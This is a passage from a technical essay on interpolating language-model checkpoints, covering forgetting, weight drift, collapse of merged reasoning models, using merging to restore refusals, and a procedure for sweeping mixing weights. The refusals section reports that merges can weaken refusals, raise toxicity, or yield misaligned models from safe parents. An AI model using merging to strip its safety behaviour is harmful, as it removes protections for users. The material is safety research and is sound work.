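Harmon and colleagues conclude that merging doesn't reliably reduce forgetting, which is a fair conclusion for these models. But they tried only two mixing weights, so they could have missed a better one, especially close to the later checkpoint.

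### Too few checkpoints, or too much drift

They offer two possible explanations, neither of which they tested. They merged only two checkpoints, while earlier studies often merged eight or more, and their checkpoints may have drifted further apart than usual.

The number of checkpoints is a poor explanation, because Lin and colleagues got good results from merging only two. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) also reports good results from interpolating between pretrained models and their official instruction-tuned versions. For Gemma 3 at 12 and 27 billion parameters, the best merge scored more than 4 points above the instruction-tuned model on MMLU-Pro. The pretrained models already outscored the instruction-tuned ones on this test, so the gain over the pretrained models was smaller, at least 1.4 and 2.4 points respectively.

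Merging also made the models less overconfident. Instruction tuning had raised the average gap between Gemma-3-12B's confidence and its accuracy from 0.02 to 0.53. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, the gap was 0.320 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.065 for a merge with $\alpha = 0.7$. The merged model's accuracy was 33.0%, compared with 31.5% and 29.1% for the two models it combined. Hu and colleagues report the best of several mixing weights on each benchmark, which favours lucky results, but the larger models' scores varied smoothly with $\alpha$, so luck probably doesn't explain the pattern. Instruction following got worse as the share of the pretrained model grew.

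Merging more checkpoints doesn't guarantee a better model. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged sets drawn from twelve fine-tuned checkpoints per base model, in four model families. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model and every checkpoint it merged. TIES and four other sophisticated methods didn't improve performance, and they reduced it when poorly tuned.

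Drift is a more plausible explanation. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changed the weights much more than RL did, in every layer. Both OpenThinker models were trained with SFT from the same checkpoint. Going by their public datasets, the one that merged well was trained on about 114,000 examples and the one that collapsed on about 1.2 million. This fits the drift explanation, but it compares only two models, and nobody has published the distances between these checkpoints alongside their merging results.

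The collapse shows that models with a shared origin don't always merge well. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) claims that any mixture of an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model from the same family has a loss at most slightly above that of the worse parent. The paper bases this claim on both models coming from the same pretrained checkpoint. OpenThinker3 and its starting checkpoint also share a pretrained checkpoint, but their mixtures were far worse than either model.

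Response length may also matter, because damage that hardly shows in short answers could ruin a reasoning model. Suppose merging gives a model a 0.01% chance per token of falling into a loop. A 100-token answer would fail about 1% of the time, but a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would fail 63% of the time. Harmon and colleagues let models write up to 32,768 tokens, while the gains that Hu and colleagues highlight are mostly on multiple-choice tests, which a model can answer briefly.

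Reasoning models can still merge successfully in some cases. Harmon and colleagues cite Pipatanakul and others, who merged a model trained for a particular language with DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model, aiming to add reasoning while preserving the first model's ability in that language. Both models came from Llama 3.3 70B.

### Merging to recover refusals

The choice of checkpoint to merge with the fine-tuned model matters most for safety. A pretrained model has had no full safety training, so mixing it back in weakens refusals along with everything else that post-training taught. Hu and colleagues found that toxicity increased as they gave the pretrained model more weight. They point out that no merge was less safe than the pretrained model, but that doesn't show that a merge is safe enough to release as an assistant.

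An earlier checkpoint that refuses reliably is a better candidate for merging. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Bhardwaj and others showed in 2024 that merging can reverse the loss of safety from fine-tuning. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a more selective method, SafeMerge, which compares the direction of each layer's update with a safety-aligned model and reverts only the layers that differ too much. SafeMerge consistently reduced harmful outputs from Llama 2 and Qwen models, with almost no loss of usefulness.

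Merging can also remove safety behaviour that both parents have. *AlignMerge* cites a study by Hammoud and others in which common merging methods produced highly misaligned models from safe parents.

Merging a reasoning model with a safety-trained one may restore safety but weaken reasoning. *ReasonAny* (2026) combined a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model with a safety-trained model. Linear merging cut the score on the GSM8K mathematics test from 86.4% to 50.6%. The paper's selective method kept the score at 85.4% and matched the safety model on a test of resistance to attacks. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the selective merge performed close to both original models.

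Refusals may also change abruptly between two checkpoints. Suppose the log-odds that the study assistant refuses a question about nerve agents are +4 at the old checkpoint and −2 at the new one. If the log-odds change in proportion to $\alpha$, the assistant refuses 12% of the time with none of the old checkpoint, 38% with a quarter of it, 73% with half and 92% with three quarters. A small share of the old weights would restore few refusals, and a share large enough to restore most of them might remove too much of the new skill.

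### Choosing the mixing weight

Before merging, developers should decide which trade-off they want, because a merge that is best for one purpose may be useless for another. They could set a minimum for one ability and maximise another, or give each a weight and add them up. Suppose the study assistant's developers want it to solve as many equations as possible while refusing at least 95% of harmful requests. They might find the following:

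| $\alpha$ | Equations solved (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (old checkpoint) | 60 | 98 |
| 0.25 | 68 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 95 |
| 0.75 | 83 | 88 |
| 1 (new checkpoint) | 85 | 80 |

The new checkpoint fails the safety requirement, and the old one solves only 60% of the equations. The merge at 0.5 meets the requirement and solves 77%, so it is a better choice than either checkpoint. If it had solved only 55%, and the merge at 0.25 had done no better, the developers should have rejected merging.

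A practical sweep could go as follows:

1. Build merges at steps of 0.1 between the two checkpoints, with an extra one at 0.95. If the checkpoints are far apart, a merge may only work very close to one end.
2. Give each merge a few dozen of the longest reasoning problems and count responses that loop or never reach an answer. This catches a collapse like OpenThinker3's before the expensive tests.
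3. Run the full tests of old and new abilities on the remaining merges and on both parents, with the same prompts and settings. The tests should include refusals, and harmless questions that look dangerous.
4. Pick the best merge on the chosen trade-off, then compare it with both parents on fresh test items.
5. Reject the merge if it no longer beats both.

The fresh items are necessary because the highest of many scores tends to overstate how good the chosen merge is. If nine merges were equally good and each score had an independent error of one point, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average.

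The sweep should also include a few checkpoints saved during the stage, which are also compromises between the old model and the new one. They need no extra training if the developers have already saved them. Interpolation beat early stopping in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but the straight line between the two models can cross a loss barrier. An intermediate checkpoint can't fall on that barrier because it lies on the path that training took. If neither compromise is good enough, the developers can go back to replay or distillation, which can reach weights off the line.
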